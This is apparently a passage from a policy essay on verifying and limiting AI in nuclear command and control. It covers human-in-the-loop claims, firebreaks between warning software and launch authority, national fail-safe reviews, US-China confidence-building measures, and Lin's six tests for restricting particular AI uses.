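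Both governments can truthfully claim to have a human in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes an extreme version of the first country, where a fully automated chain turns sensor data into a confident recommendation for the national leader. This technically meets the requirement, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied.

Satellite images would not show what happens at the consoles, and Lin points out that AI development, which is largely civilian, also takes place indoors. Inspectors inside a command post would have to read the code actually running on the computers, but a determined government could disguise the code's purpose or install a different version after they left. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

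Even honest access to the code would not be enough, because the two countries differ in what their officers do. An inspector would also need records of the officers' exercises. Suppose each country's officers work through 1,000 practice warnings, and instructors have planted errors in 20 of them. The first country's officers approve 998 and catch two of the errors. The second country's officers approve 980 and catch all 20. The approval rates are close, at 99.8% and 98%, even though the first group missed 18 errors and the second missed none. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that officers are failing to check the machine, since they may be checking it well and finding that it is almost always right.

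To tell the two groups apart, the inspector would have to know which warnings were false and how the officers recognised them. But an enemy could use a list of the false warnings that officers accept to deceive them, and a list of the real ones they reject to attack unnoticed. This is Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, in which the evidence that would satisfy one state endangers the other. A government could also mislead the inspectors by training one excellent crew especially for them.

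Governments may not know the answer for their own systems either. In a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, Jack Shanahan wrote that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American command system during a real crisis. Exercises help, but officers in an exercise know that no missiles are coming, so the crew that caught all 20 errors might still believe a false alarm in a real crisis.

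Outsiders have some evidence, such as published doctrine, budget requests, testimony to parliaments and their own intelligence. This evidence might expose a government that broke its promise and hid it poorly, but it could hardly prove that a government was keeping its promise.

### Barriers between the software and the weapons

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". In a July speech, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which publishes the magazine, proposed "firebreaks" as possible safeguards. These are automatic barriers in a command system that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person has approved it. For example, a state would keep its early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority.

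A state could discuss where its barriers were without revealing how its warning software worked. It is also easier to show that two systems are unconnected than to show how a program behaves, because an inspector could trace the cables between two rooms without reading any code. But the inspector could vouch only for those rooms on that day, and an enemy would want a map of the connections.

Firebreaks would reduce the danger that faulty or compromised software starts a launch by itself. They would help much less in the first country in the example, because the machine's recommendation would still reach the launch crews through the officer who approved it.

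The options are still being developed. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that is meant to produce "a comprehensive menu of specific options".

### Reviews that a state runs on itself

A government can look for faults in its own system even if it can't prove anything to its rivals. It can do so through a nuclear fail-safe review, a regular and independent examination of how well a state's weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

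Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also says that too few people could carry out the reviews, because the developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

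A review of this kind could cover intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, which the Lima statement leaves out. The state would show classified information to reviewers with security clearance, and would only have to tell other countries that the review had taken place. That makes the proposal unusually practical, but rivals would have to trust the result without being able to check it.

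Su and colleagues want reviewers to examine technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. They also suggest that states which already cooperate on strategic matters develop a common way to assess AI risks. They cite the precedent of cooperation in the 1980s on permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Better locks on one state's weapons make everybody safer by reducing the danger of unauthorised use, and better tests for warning software also make everybody safer.

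A December 2024 article in War on the Rocks proposes that reviewers hold systems to a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This is more demanding than a promise of human oversight, because a system could exceed the limit even with a person at every console. But very small probabilities are hard to establish. If a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests in a row, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million warnings, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

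No state has data from three million realistic crises, so engineers would have to calculate the overall risk from the failure rates of separate parts. The result would be badly wrong if those parts tended to fail together. A ceiling would still be useful as a design target, because a government would have to write down its assumptions, which reviewers could then question.

### Reports, dialogue and shared definitions

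Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states go beyond national reviews and report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts. They would disclose where they use AI in nuclear command and what they do to reduce the risks, and the group would consider further limits. In his September editorial for Arms Control Today, he also proposes independent audits. The December 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command only urges states to publish national policies affirming that these systems will stay under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

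A government can leave whatever it likes out of a report. The report would still give other states a specific claim to question, and a government that published a false claim would risk embarrassment if an official later leaked the truth.

Su and colleagues suggest that the nuclear-armed states begin by each naming the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising, and work out together how these might cause problems in different command functions. A UN study could collect governments' views on which risks deserve priority. States would find it easier to disclose concerns than software, though a state that admitted a particular fear might also reveal a weakness.

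Su and colleagues also propose a declaration for all nuclear-armed states and for allies that might be consulted about nuclear use. It would include the states that have taken no clear position, and could add principles on thorough testing and regular review. They accept that principles alone are not enough. Much of the practical work would happen inside each country, through regulation and contracts with the companies that supply the technology.

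The United States and China have already begun a more modest approach. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In an incident, a state would disclose that something had gone wrong and perhaps that it was unintended. This would help most if a malfunction looked like an attack.

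The two governments may have different incidents in mind. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Still, measures of this kind are easier to adopt than a treaty. Lawfare attributes their revival partly to the political difficulty of making treaties, and points out that the US government can adopt the measures without congressional approval.

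Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), by an American and a Chinese author, considers steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. If they agreed on such uses, each would have to disclose its policy but not the system behind it. This would help close the gap between a shared principle and its application, although neither country could check what the other had built.

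An earlier exchange shows how difficult it would be to choose where to start. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes rules that require or prohibit certain behaviour to make a military AI crisis less likely from preparations that would limit the damage if one occurred. Xiao's reply from Tsinghua University, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, highlights the Brookings paper's acknowledgment that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely any type of AI crisis is. Without one, the two governments can't easily rank the dangers. Xiao adds that confidence-building will have to overcome the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to the other.

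### Limits on particular uses

States could also ban AI from specified command functions. The most obvious candidate is automated retaliation, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls highly risky and advises states to avoid. Kimball would also keep AI-assisted software out of target selection, in war plans and during a nuclear conflict. That would go well beyond Lima and cover software that ranks strike options. To prove compliance, however, a state would have to show how it chooses its targets.

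Lin doubts that states can rely on mutual bans, and offers six tests that a government could use to limit its own use of AI. The more tests a use passes, the less risky it is likely to be. The table applies the tests to three uses.

| Test | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Classifying a radar track | Ranking strike options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the consequences of a mistake small? | Usually | No | No |
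| Do companies do something similar? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Do people have time to review the output? | Yes | Minutes at most | Little |
| Can they compare it with a known truth? | Yes | Partly, using other sensors | No |
| Can the rest of the system work without the AI? | Yes | Yes, if the older system remains | Yes, if staff can still prepare options |
| Can people prevent the worst results of a failure? | Yes | Yes, if the leader can wait | Not after launch |

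Lin does not offer a way to combine the answers, because the tests measure different things. But the answers suggest different rules for the three uses. Maintenance software needs little more than ordinary testing. AI in early warning might be acceptable if the older system kept running and leaders did not have to act on a single alarm. The case for a ban is much stronger for software that ranks options in a crisis, when staff have little time and no correct answer to check the ranking against.

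A pause would be easier to accept than a permanent ban. Governments could agree not to deploy AI for a given function until they agreed on how to test it, and could continue research in the meantime. But a pause would be just as hard to verify, and each government might suspect the others of using it to catch up.

### Outward or upstream

If China confirms Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks, the principle would widen from nuclear use to all major military operations. This could prevent some of the nuclear crises that begin in a conventional war. Lin gives the example of an AI system with authority to attack satellites, some of which also serve the enemy's nuclear forces.

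But armed forces want automation much more in conventional war. In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip*, the Center for AI Policy expects agreement on conventional autonomous weapons to be far harder to reach than agreement on nuclear weapons, because automation can bring a decisive advantage in battle without nuclear consequences. A government that gave up that advantage would want strong evidence that its enemy had done the same.

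There might be slightly more evidence to find for conventional weapons, because states use them in war and an opponent can recover a crashed drone and study how it worked. Nobody can examine a nuclear command system this way. But wreckage would seldom show whether a commander had thought about the operation or simply accepted a machine's plan.

Widening the principle to cover the earlier stages of nuclear decision-making would affect fewer weapons but more of each decision. Shanahan argued for more attention to these stages at a September event on AI in nuclear operations. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) says the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with direct authority over the weapons.

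Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority, from the hardware and software that make it possible. The Lima statement concerns authority. A leader could apply the same sort of rule to more decisions with a one-sentence statement. Extending the principle to the hardware and software would mean setting rules for them, such as what data the officers must be able to see for themselves and how much time they must have. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), which the Arms Control Association published days before the Lima meeting, found that none of the main international efforts dealt adequately with decision-support systems, and urged the incoming US administration to widen their scope.

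The three-power paper already extends human control to actions that inform a nuclear decision. Getting China and Russia to accept that wording would be the simplest first step toward covering what happens before the decision, but their agreement would not show how often officers reject a machine's advice.

States could also make that advice less dangerous by changing their forces. Lin notes that if a state got rid of its missiles in fixed silos, which are vulnerable to a first strike, a false alarm would put less pressure on its leader. Lin does not recommend this step, and it would require a state to give up weapons it may value for other reasons. But it is one of the few upstream measures that a rival could check, since satellites could confirm that the silos were gone.

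The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* discusses a July 2026 appeal by Nobel laureates and other experts, which asked for longer decision times as well as meaningful human control. The paper points out that states can reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons, but AI is already part of intelligence analysis, planning and many other activities, so nuclear weapons and AI need different instruments. Longer decision times fit that advice because they would help leaders deal with bad warnings without requiring anyone to find and remove every piece of AI.

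### Objections to going further

Secrecy is the most immediate obstacle, but it affects some proposals less than others. Fail-safe reviews can stay inside one government, and states can discuss testing standards without revealing any test results. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organisations adopt it than on the abilities of any one model. If so, states could learn something useful by comparing how they train officers to question software, without sharing the software itself, though each would have to trust the others' accounts of their training.

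Cheating is another worry. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that they can turn into binding constraints, which put states that honour them at a disadvantage to those that don't. This is a serious objection to a ban on using AI to find an enemy's submarines, because a state that cheated would gain an advantage over one that complied. The objection is much weaker against a firebreak. A barrier that stops faulty American software from starting a launch makes the United States safer even if China never builds one, provided that the barrier doesn't prevent a launch the President has ordered.

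Strict limits could also deprive states of better early warning, which AI could provide according to a 2024 article in War on the Rocks and Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Lin also sees ways for AI to strengthen human control. It could flag for human review signs of trouble among people with access to nuclear weapons, or confirm someone's identity from the way they walk.

Lin believes that an AI system combining all the warning data during the false alarm of 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report. The officers found the error by looking at the sensor data directly, so a good rule would preserve separate ways of checking the evidence instead of banning AI from early warning altogether.

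Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself. According to Su and colleagues, their officials feared that emphasizing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI because of this objection. A wider agreement could address the objection as the Seoul document did, by referring to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

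False reassurance is harder to prevent. If both countries in the example signed a stronger declaration, the first might feel less need to check whether its officers ever disagreed with the machine. Each signatory could reduce that danger by agreeing to plant false warnings in its own exercises and have independent reviewers count how many its officers caught. Its leaders would see the results even though its rivals would not.
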